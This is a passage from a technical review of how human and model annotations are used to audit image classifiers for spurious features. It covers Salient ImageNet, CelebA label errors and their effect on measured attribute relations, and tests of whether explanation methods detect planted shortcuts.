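Salient ImageNet kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes. For each neuron, five workers saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and copies altered to exaggerate the pattern it detected. Each worker then decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose either a separate object or the background, the pattern counted as spurious.

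Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. For three classes, including "space bar" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

Workers looked at only five images per feature, but Singla and Feizi extended each judgement to the 65 images of the class that most activated the feature's neuron. To check this, they asked workers whether the heat maps still marked the same thing on the images in this set that activated the neuron least. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said they did. The heat maps could then replace hand-drawn outlines, which would have been far more expensive.

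They used these regions to test an ordinary ResNet-50 that was 95.4% accurate on drakes. Adding faint noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. A few cheap judgements had therefore identified regions that also mattered to a different network.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the work to all 1,000 classes. The total rose to 5,000 features, including 630 spurious ones across 357 classes. This time they applied each judgement to 260 images. Workers confirmed the heat maps for 96.5% of the features that belonged to the object but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the labels are less reliable for the spurious features, which matter most to an audit.

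In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) report that each task in this extension paid 10 cents, or about $8 an hour, and that 137 workers completed an average of 140 tasks each. That makes 19,200 judgements, $1,920 in pay and about 240 hours of work. The pay works out to roughly $4 for each of the 468 new spurious features, excluding fees and the separate check of the heat maps.

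Wang and colleagues also found that the same labels can be reused in many audits. They measured how much the accuracy of 89 networks fell when a class's spurious features were weak or absent. Every network's accuracy, averaged over classes, was lower on those images, and the classes with large drops were largely the same across networks (average r² = 0.69). Relation labels can also be reused, but only for networks with the same attributes.

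The annotation costs little partly because it covers only five features per class, a quarter of one percent of the possible class-neuron pairs. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features in fourth and fifth place than higher in the ranking, which suggests that many others lie further down.

They also warn that the method may miss properties with no clear location, such as gender, which is a serious limitation for a case like lipstick. It may still detect some of these properties, since Wang and colleagues found features in a CelebA hair-colour classifier that responded to the face instead of the hair, and the images that activated them most showed people of similar skin colour.

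### One researcher and thirteen hours

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues covered ImageNet with even less labour. They looked for combinations of neurons that vary together among the training images of a class, rather than single neurons. These combinations separate different kinds of image within the class, such as hummingbirds at a feeder and hummingbirds at a flower.

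For each of the 128 combinations that varied most, the researchers started from a plain grey picture and altered it to strengthen the combination. They kept the ten combinations whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. If the picture for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the prediction.

A machine-learning researcher inspected these pictures along with five training images and heat maps for each combination. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 of the 10,000 combinations as spurious. A second person checked those and kept 322, in 230 classes. Nobody rechecked the other 9,663, so any spurious combinations the researcher missed would not have been found.

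These 322 features are fewer than the 630 in the extended Salient ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter standard. They required a feature to trigger the prediction without the object, while Singla and colleagues counted any feature outside the object. The smaller list includes features that the larger one lacks, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car".

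Confirming the faults took more judgements than finding them. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the spurious feature without the object. Two people had to agree on each photograph, so this took at least 15,000 judgements, not counting those on rejected photographs. Three recent networks trained only on ImageNet separated these photographs from real examples of the class with average AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88. These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a photograph qualified only if at least two of four other classifiers had misclassified it.

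### Leaving the judgement to a language model

A language model can also identify spurious features if they have names. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on classifiers that first score an image for concepts such as "beach" or "hooked beak" and then predict the class from those scores. Judging whether "beach" is spurious for "waterbird" is much like labelling a relation between two attributes.

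Six graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious, and GPT-3.5-turbo did the same when given each concept's name and a one-line description of the task. Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the classifier. They gave more weight to images that broke the link between a marked concept and the class, and they blended pictures of the marked concepts into other images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

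| Dataset | Before | Retrained with students' marks | Retrained with GPT-3.5's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.8% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| MetaShift | 84.5% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The model's marks were about as useful as the students'. The gap between them on Waterbirds means little, because results there had a standard deviation of 16 points across the students' sessions. On CelebA hair colour, where only the model marked concepts, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

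This measures how useful the marks were, not how accurate. GPT-3.5 marked more concepts than the students did, and over-marking can do harm. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted the concepts it had marked, without retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5%. The students' marks are also a loose standard, because any two students agreed on only about half of the named concepts. The task was also fairly easy, because the researchers had added background concepts such as "forest" to the list.

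Wang and colleagues suggest automating the judgement for features without names by having software outline the object and flag any feature whose heat map falls mostly outside it. They still prefer to keep a person involved, and estimate that inspecting a class takes 30 to 40 seconds with a good interface. That is about ten hours for all of ImageNet, so automation would save little time.

### Leaving the image labels to a vision-language model

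Image labels make up most of the budget, so automating them would save the most. Lu and Zhong asked LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about pictures, 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 CelebA images. They estimate the cost at just over $4 per 1,000 images, compared with $530 to $2,420 for human annotators. At that rate, labeling all of CelebA would cost less than $900.

The model agreed with CelebA's labels 79.5% of the time. Two reviewers then judged the labels on which the model and CelebA differed, and the model matched the resulting majority on 89.1% of labels. This second figure favors the model, because the model's own label counted as one of the votes and nobody rechecked the labels on which it agreed with CelebA. CelebA's own labels matched the same majority on 90.4%, so by this fairer comparison the model was almost as good as the original annotation.

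The average hides large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Model agrees with CelebA | Reviewers sided with the model | Reviewers sided with CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 970 of 1,000 | 2 | 28 |
| Double chin | 957 | 23 | 20 |
| Wearing lipstick | 906 | 61 | 33 |
| Bangs | 838 | 17 | 145 |
| Attractive | 591 | 111 | 298 |
| Pale skin | 226 | 406 | 368 |

For lipstick, the reviewers preferred the model's answer almost twice as often as CelebA's. For double chins, the high agreement means little because the label is rare. LLaVA-NeXT had only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better on clear attributes, but they can't improve much on attributes people disagree about.

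For an audit, the kind of labeling error matters more than the number of errors. If a vision-language model infers lipstick from gender, it will tend to label women as wearing lipstick and men as not wearing it. A classifier with the same fault would appear correct on the images that should expose it. Lu and Zhong acknowledge that the model's biases may have affected their results but did not check its errors separately for men and women. An inexpensive precaution would be to have people label a small sample of the rare combinations, such as men wearing lipstick.

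Models do better when the suspicious feature is easy to see. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model, without human labels, to describe what distinguishes one image from others. They applied it to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained a patch, and it found 83.4% of all the images with patches. Removing the flagged images and retraining the classifier's final layer reduced the error rate that patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%, so most of the errors remained even though the labels were accurate and nearly free.

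## How reliable the annotations are

An audit depends on the image labels used to teach the network attributes and the relation labels used to judge the relations it learned. Several groups have checked CelebA's image labels, but apparently no one has published a check of the relation labels used by Zhang and colleagues.

Little is known about how CelebA's labels were produced. Wu and colleagues note that the paper introducing the dataset credits a professional labelling company but gives no definitions or estimate of accuracy. Park and He (2026) add in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that the documentation includes little about how the labellers settled ambiguous cases.

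### How often people agree

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 40 attributes on the same 1,000 faces, and only 12 of the attributes reached 95% agreement. They also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images showing the same photograph of a face, and counted how often the dataset's labels contradicted each other within a pair.

| Attribute | Faces on which two people disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels (of 5,068) |
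|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 |
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Double chin | 58 | 139 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 |

For the last three attributes, the two people agreed about as often as if they had tossed coins. Chance alone also produces high agreement on rare attributes. The two people agreed on 94% of faces for "double chin", but they would have agreed on 91% if each had picked 4.7% of the faces at random (the share with this label in CelebA).

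Agreement between people on an attribute is hard to predict. Lu and Zhong sorted the 40 attributes by their own judgement, calling lipstick and smiling "objective" and an open mouth "semi-subjective", but the two annotators disagreed roughly eight times as often on lipstick and smiling as on an open mouth.

The "high cheekbones" labels are consistent but may still be unreliable. CelebA's labels for this attribute differ on only 7% of the duplicate pairs, but two new annotators disagreed on half of the faces. Perhaps one person labelled both copies using the same personal standard, and comparing duplicates can't reveal errors that a labeller repeats.

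Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, had already found that some CelebA labels, including "oval face" and "pointy nose", changed between photographs of the same person. Their evidence is weaker because the angle and lighting also change.

### Errors that fall mostly on one value

Wu and colleagues estimated how many of CelebA's labels are wrong for the 12 attributes with high agreement. Two people checked at least 500 images for each attribute value and settled their disagreements. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had earlier asked three people to check all 40 attributes, using 50 images for each value. Their error rates below are calculated from the accuracy and precision they report.

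| Attribute | Wrong when marked true, Wu | Wrong when marked false, Wu | Wrong when marked true, Terhörst | Wrong when marked false, Terhörst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8% | 0% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 32% | 0% |
| Wearing necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% | 28% | 2% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 20% | 8% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 6% | 8% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 0% | 18% |
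| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 12% | 8% |

(The abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper gives the figures for "mouth slightly open" the other way round. The table and the text are probably right, because the share of images marked true rose from 48% to 63% when they corrected the labels.)

Both audits found lopsided errors for baldness and neckties. Their results for goatees differ widely, at 6% and 57%, and with a sample of 50 that gap is too large to be explained by chance. The two teams probably used different standards for what counts as a goatee. Wu and colleagues note that short facial hair is ambiguous, and Terhörst and colleagues warn that their results reflect the opinions of three people and are only indicators.

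Cropping may explain part of the difference for accessories. Wu and colleagues counted a necklace as present only if it was visible in the cropped face, whereas the original labellers may have seen the whole photograph. This matters for the audit by Zhang and colleagues, who also cropped the faces, because three of their five CelebA blind spots link "attractive" with earrings, neckties and necklaces. Wu and colleagues could not confirm earrings in 17% of the images marked as having them, neckties in 30% and necklaces in 56%. If Zhang and colleagues cropped the faces similarly, the necklace was often missing from the image given to the network.

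Lopsided errors distort results most in small groups. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 men, 100 of whom wear lipstick, and the labellers wrongly mark 2% of the others as wearing it. The label "wearing lipstick" then appears on 298 men, 198 of whom wear none. A perfect classifier would seem to be right on only 34% of this group.

Zhang and colleagues tested their failure modes on rare combinations like this one and assumed CelebA's labels were correct, so label errors may account for some of the drop in accuracy. They probably don't account for all of it, because the baseline also selected the rarest combination for each pair, using the same labels, and accuracy dropped much less on those combinations.

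Label errors can also be common among images collected because classifiers fail on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, with a separate set of human annotations. Of the 5,464 images that could be compared, 32% had no correct label. Researchers should therefore check the labels in a suspected failure mode before trying to explain it.

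### What independent errors do to a relation

Let A be 1 if an attribute is really present and 0 if it is absent, and let Ã be the label. Labellers miss a share α of the images where the attribute is present, and wrongly mark a share β of those where it is absent. For a given A, the label then averages

β + (1 − α − β)A

If the errors have nothing to do with a second attribute B once A is known, the covariance between the label and B shrinks by a constant factor:

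Cov(Ã, B) = (1 − α − β) Cov(A, B)

The audits report how many *labels* are wrong, while α and β are shares of the images with a given true value, so the figures need converting. Take 1,000 images, half of them marked "mouth slightly open". By Wu and colleagues' rates, about 104 of the 500 images marked false show an open mouth, and 8 of the 500 marked true show a closed one. That makes 596 open mouths and 404 closed ones:

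α = 104 / 596 ≈ 0.17

β = 8 / 404 ≈ 0.02

The factor is about 0.8, so a true covariance of 0.10 would be measured as 0.08. If the second attribute's labels also have independent errors, the covariance is multiplied by a second factor. For lipstick, that factor is about 0.82, based on the error rates from Terhörst and colleagues (10% wrong when marked true, 8% when marked false). The measured covariance would then be about two thirds of the true one.

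Label errors can shrink correlations more than covariances when an attribute is rare. About 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are labeled "bald". With Wu and colleagues' error rates, the covariance for baldness again falls to about 0.8 of its true value, but the correlation falls to about 0.67. A correlation divides the covariance by the spread of each variable, and the many false "bald" labels increase the spread.

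Independent errors can therefore hide a relation in the labels, but they can't create one. They can reverse a relation only if α and β add up to more than 1.

Labelling errors may have an even smaller effect on a *learned* relation. If P is the probability that an attribute is present in an image, the probability that the image has the label is β + (1 − α − β)P, which rises whenever P does. A network that learned the label's probability perfectly would have gradients in the same direction as one that learned P, so the cosine between two attributes would not change. In practice some effect is likely, because real networks learn from limited data and can memorise wrong labels, and because the mask that Zhang and colleagues apply depends on the size of the gradients. The formula doesn't give the size of this effect.

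### Errors that follow another attribute

Now suppose the photographs show stage actors, half of them women, and half of each sex wear lipstick. Lipstick and gender are unrelated. In 20% of the photographs the labellers can't see the lips well, and they guess that women wear lipstick and men do not. They will mark 60% of the women and 40% of the men. If q is the share of women, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of women and men with the label, then

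Cov = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

This correlation of 0.2 exists only in the labels, and more photographs from the same labellers would not change it. Using gender also helps a network reduce its training loss on these labels, so if an audit found that the network linked lipstick with gender, the finding would be correct, even though the photographs were balanced.

Park and He report a correlation of −0.79 between the lipstick and "male" labels in CelebA. Much of this must be real, since few men in celebrity photographs wear lipstick. How much comes from guessing is unknown, because neither of the two audits of error rates looked at men and women separately.

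There is some evidence that other CelebA labels depend on gender. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) looked through examples of 26 attributes and judged by eye that the labels for six of them depend on gender: "young", "attractive", "arched eyebrows", "bushy eyebrows", "pointy nose" and "receding hairline". For example, men labelled "young" looked much older to them than women with the same label. They give no error rates. Lipstick is not on their list, presumably because they left out attributes that fewer than 1% of men or fewer than 1% of women have.

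The errors in "mouth slightly open" are not random either. By the rates above, about 112 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors depended only on whether the mouth was open, no network could match more than about 89% of the labels. Four networks that Wu and colleagues trained on the original labels matched about 94% of the original test labels, so they must have learned to predict many of the errors. The same networks matched only 85% to 86% of the corrected test labels.

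They may have partly learned a different idea of "slightly open". Wu and colleagues count a mouth as open if it holds a straw or a cigarette, even when the lips touch elsewhere, and the original labellers may not have. But Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) found in *ProbLog4Fairness* that the errors also correlate with the attributes "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "blurry".

The labeling errors seem to have changed which parts of the image a network relied on. Wu and colleagues averaged heat maps over the test images for one of their networks. The averaged map focused on the mouth after training on corrected labels, but had no clear focus there after training on the original ones. This is a comparison by eye of only one network, but it suggests that bad labels can produce the kind of fault an audit is meant to find, even without any skew in the choice of photographs.

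### Relations that people can dispute

A relation between two attributes may also have no correct label. Zhang and colleagues discuss two such cases. A network might use rosy cheeks to recognise lipstick, although the two are only indirectly related. Neckties and moustaches are related because both are associated with being male, but they appear in different parts of the picture.

They give the auditor three options for a pair such as moustache and necktie. The auditor can label it "not related", and the method then checks whether the network uses the moustache as evidence for the necktie. The auditor can instead label it positive, which accepts the moustache as fair evidence, or leave the pair out.

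The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose that unrelated pairs have a mean cosine of 0 and "probably positive" pairs have a mean of 0.35. By the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues use, this is what happens to neckties and moustaches:

| Learned mean cosine | Labelled "not related" | Labelled "probably positive" | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Failure mode | No fault | Not checked |
| 0.05 | No fault | Blind spot | Not checked |

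In both of these cases, the network counts as faulty under one of the two labels. The positive label is the odder choice here, since it penalises a network for recognising a necktie without checking for a moustache. No label lets an auditor allow a network to use the moustache as evidence without requiring it, and the closest option is to leave the pair out.

People looking at the same photographs can also apply different standards. *LogicNet* sorts CelebA's attribute pairs into strong, weak, and independent or ambiguous relations, based on the researchers' knowledge because no official definitions exist. Its rules treat "bald" and "receding hairline" as contradictory, and 1,503 CelebA images break that rule. Someone who sees baldness as the last stage of a receding hairline would expect a positive relation.

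A single label may also fail to describe a relation that differs between groups. Park and He sorted CelebA's attributes into seven bundles of attributes that tend to occur together. Compared with a youthful, made-up look, the bundle that combines facial hair, signs of age, body size and neckties lowered the odds of the label "attractive" much more for women than for men. The positive relation that Zhang and colleagues expected between "attractive" and neckties might therefore hold for one sex but not the other.

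### Do a few wrong relation labels matter?

Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over many pairs makes up for a wrong relation label, but they did not test this, for instance by changing some labels and repeating the analysis.

The argument is sound for the attribute scores as long as the mistakes are few and unconnected, but mistakes about relations are often connected. A person with an unusual idea of what "attractive" means could mislabel ten of that attribute's pairs. If the attribute has 30 labelled pairs and each mistake adds 1.5 nats to a pair's score, the average rises by 0.5 nats. Labelling more pairs doesn't reduce this increase if the person misjudges the same share of them.

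Averaging does not reduce the effect of wrong labels on the lists of individual faults, because each pair is listed separately. If 2% of the 597 CelebA labels were wrong, about 12 pairs would be mislabelled. Pairs rank higher when they fit their label badly, as mislabelled pairs usually do, so these 12 could take up nearly half of a list of 25 failure modes.

The accuracy test is a partial safeguard against unreliable relation labels. A large drop in accuracy on the top five failure modes means that the network's predictions differed from the image labels there, even if the relation labels are wrong. The blind spots were not tested this way.

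It is also not known how well people would agree on the relations. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several people, but they don't report how many annotators they used, what instructions they gave or how often the annotators agreed. In a fairly similar task, the students who marked spurious concepts for Enouen and Galhotra agreed on only about half of them.

Anyone who measures agreement on relations will have to allow for chance, since 92% of the CelebA pairs are "not related". Two people who chose labels at random, with the frequencies that Zhang and colleagues report, would agree on about 85% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

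κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agreed on 95% of pairs, kappa would be about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the disagreements would probably be over the few pairs that at least one person thinks are related.

Both gaps would be easy to fill without training another network, because the cosines don't depend on the relation labels. An auditor can change a random 2% or 5% of the labels, recompute the scores and see which faults stay on the list. Recomputing the scores with each person's labels separately would show which faults everyone would recognise and which depend on whom the auditor asked.

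### Reducing label errors

Written definitions are the obvious first step, because a sentence of instructions could settle whether glasses pushed up onto the head count as eyeglasses and whether scarves and visors count as hats. These cases accounted for all three disagreements about eyeglasses and most of those about hats in Wu and colleagues' test.

*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* gave annotators a document with definitions and examples. The document defines the "chin area", for instance, as the part of the face between vertical lines through the outer corners of the eyes. A new annotator given the same document agreed with 94% of the existing labels on 1,000 images.

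It is hard to tell how much the document helped, because there was no comparison group without it. Wu and colleagues' two annotators, who seem to have had only informal definitions, also averaged 94% agreement on CelebA's five facial hair attributes. But the newer labels make finer distinctions, such as short, medium and long beards, and the images were chosen because most of them show facial hair. Both make the task harder, so the same agreement is probably an improvement.

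The facial hair dataset also lets annotators record that the relevant part of the face is not visible, so they don't have to guess. Guesses are dangerous for an audit because people are likely to base them on other attributes. Wu and colleagues added the same option for mouths, used it for 797 images, and dropped another 166 as unusable. Together these are only about 0.5% of CelebA, but much of the dataset was not checked manually.

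Terhörst and colleagues left many more values blank, 20% in total, because they built a new face dataset by training classifiers on existing labels and keeping only the confident predictions. Three people agreed with 91% of the remaining labels, compared with 85% for CelebA. But a classifier that infers lipstick from gender may be least confident about men who wear it, so the blanks would fall on the images an audit needs. Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may favour situations in which the classifier is confident.

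Having several people annotate each image is a good way to reduce accidental errors. If three annotators each make independent errors on 10% of images, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Liu and Guo used this method to label 1,293 people in two other datasets, but did not measure how much it improved the labels. Majority voting would not help with the stage actors, because all three annotators would make the same guess.

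Correcting existing labels is the best-supported approach. Wu and colleagues first relabelled CelebA's test set for "mouth slightly open" by hand. They trained several classifiers on different parts of it, ran them on the remaining images and grouped those images by how much the classifiers agreed. People then checked a sample from each group. Groups with an estimated error below 5% were accepted, and the rest were labelled by hand or went through another round. People labelled 60,858 images in total, or 30% of the dataset.

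Networks trained and tested on the corrected labels reached 95.2% to 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94% when trained and tested on the original labels. This comparison understates the improvement because the original test labels shared the errors of the training labels. When all networks are tested on the corrected labels, those trained on the corrected labels are more accurate by about ten percentage points.

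*LogicNet* extended the corrections to more attributes in the validation and test sets. In total, 63,557 images, or 32% of the dataset, had at least one changed label. When another annotator relabelled 1,000 of them, the consistency was only 89%, so the corrected labels are not a perfect standard either.

A developer who can't correct every label can measure the errors on a sample and allow for them in training. Adriaensen and colleagues describe the errors as a small set of probabilities, such as the chance that labellers miss an open mouth on a smiling face. The network predicts the true value, and the training procedure applies these probabilities before comparing the prediction with the recorded label. On "mouth slightly open", this method recovered part of the benefit of training on corrected labels. It worked much better when it allowed for smiling, blur and high cheekbones together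 than when it allowed for only one of them, so a developer who considers only one source of error may gain little.

The sample can be fairly small. To estimate one error rate to within ε, with confidence γ, it is enough to check

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

images. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is about 184. To find out whether lipstick labels depend on gender, a developer would need four such samples: women and men, each with and without lipstick. Three of them would be easy to collect from CelebA. Men who really wear lipstick would be much harder to find.

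## Do these audits find shortcuts nobody named in advance?

Better labels help an audit only with attributes that somebody chose to label. A hospital's name stamped on an X-ray may have no label, but a classifier can still rely on it. To test whether a detection method would notice such a cue, researchers add one to the training images of one class and train a network on the altered set, then train another network on the original images. After checking that only the first network relies on the cue, they test whether the method, or a person using it, can tell the two networks apart.

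The detection rate is the share of reliant networks that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. A method that flags every network has a detection rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. If 10 networks out of 100 rely on a hidden cue, a method with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 8 reliant networks and 18 clean ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct.

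The same arithmetic applies to pairs of attributes. If a classifier had learned no spurious correlation in any of CelebA's 549 "not related" pairs, an audit that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce about 27 false flags, more than the 25 failure modes that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The tests of relation-based methods described so far do not provide these rates, because the researchers always knew which relation to check. The tests used skewed training sets, a planted eyebrow bias and known watermarks.

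### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the best-known test with a cue that users did not know about. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always indicated one particular class.

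To measure reliance directly, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of the images switched, and as clean if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% did.

They first tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map. For images with the tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones.

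| Heat map | Bone age, reliant | Bone age, clean | Knee, reliant | Knee, clean | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that did not. On dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not rely on it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a network relied on it.

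The blur was harder to find even for someone who knew about it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35 for reliant networks. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on bone age, apparently for the same measure, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who has no tagged images by comparing, on ordinary images, the maps of networks that rely on the tag with those of clean networks. They conclude that these maps did not reliably reveal the tag. The results are less clear than that, because the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But two clean networks might differ just as much, and a user with one network has nothing to compare it with.

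### Concepts that nobody tested

The same study covered TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user supplies images with and without the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them. TCAV then calculates how often a small step in that direction raises the class score.

When the researchers tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on it and gave no false alarms on clean networks. It performed poorly with blur. When they tested only six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect, the scores of reliant and clean networks did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the scores were equal, but it gives an auditor no basis for suspecting a shortcut. An attribute audit with a fixed list has much the same limitation.

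Segmenting images and treating the segments as concepts did not solve the problem. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about the possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

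| Participants saw | Clean, not told | Reliant, not told | Clean, told | Reliant, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cue and saw TCAV scores rejected the classifier that relied on it. Heat maps and TCAV scores lowered the median rating by a point among participants who had not been told about the cue, but only to 3, a neutral answer. Experts might do better. Only 51 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field.

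An earlier test, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar outcome. Its images showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The heat maps highlighted the background, but users did not convincingly reject the classifier.

These networks relied very heavily on their cues, and weaker reliance may be harder to detect. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a dataset that allows for weaker reliance, in which a coloured patch, a background or an overall tint matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images.

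### Traces that a trained classifier can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity index is a poor measure. On a simple task with drawn shapes, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while an ideal heat map scored 1.

They replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 clean ones. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30 of each. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy is

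accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

so guessing gives 50%. Heat maps allowed 72% to 83% accuracy, and lists of influential training images about 80% to 89%. Heat maps worked even on images of the cue's class from which the cue was missing (84% to 90%).

Explanations can therefore contain traces of a cue that people overlook. But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose status was known, half of them trained with the cue it had to detect, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such set of networks.

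### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Medical images suit this kind of test because real scans carry many marks unrelated to disease. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The test images had the same mix, so accuracy rose with the share of altered images and did not reveal the shortcut.

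Their main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell among the 10% of pixels an explanation ranked highest. Ranking pixels at random would give about 0.1. The best of the six techniques were SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the prediction, and Attri-Net, a network that makes its predictions from heat maps it draws itself. Both did better than Grad-CAM, which Serianni and colleagues used for their attention overlaps, and latent shift, which Cohen and colleagues used for their counterfactuals.

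SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue. This fits the earlier study, where its explanations closely resembled the tag even in clean networks. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), reports a score of 0.747 for a planted tag. The score fell to 0.002 when the researchers steered the network away from the tag during training.

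Sun and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour is too strong for unknown cues. Their measure uses the cue's location, which an auditor would not know, and the study had no human participants. Their test for false alarms is also flawed because they scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the cue. If a network trained without the cue changes its prediction because of it, highlighting the cue is correct rather than a false alarm.

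### Searching without a fixed list

Some newer methods use a model to propose possible shortcuts. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent tools for generating and editing pictures. The agent proposes an attribute that a classifier may rely on, tests it on new pictures, and starts again if the scores don't fit.

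They tested it on 130 constructed models, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when there is no beach. In comparisons with three simpler methods, a language model rated the agent's descriptions closer to the truth about 60% of the time when the model relied strongly on the attribute. Ten further models each relied on two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five for which either was enough, perhaps because it stopped after finding one.

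Every model in the benchmark had a planted reliance, so the test can't measure how often the agent would report a reliance that isn't there. The agent was also worse at finding reliances that contradict stereotypes, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limited the hypotheses it generated. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer language models may well do better.

Related methods exist for audio and text. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and let people judge them. They trained classifiers with and without spurious correlations, and their method revealed, for example, that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. For text, *UNMASK* has a language model propose patterns from unlabelled training examples,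 and each pattern comes with a rule that a program can check on any text. An image pattern such as "slightly blurred" is harder to turn into an exact rule.

### Probes that learn the surroundings

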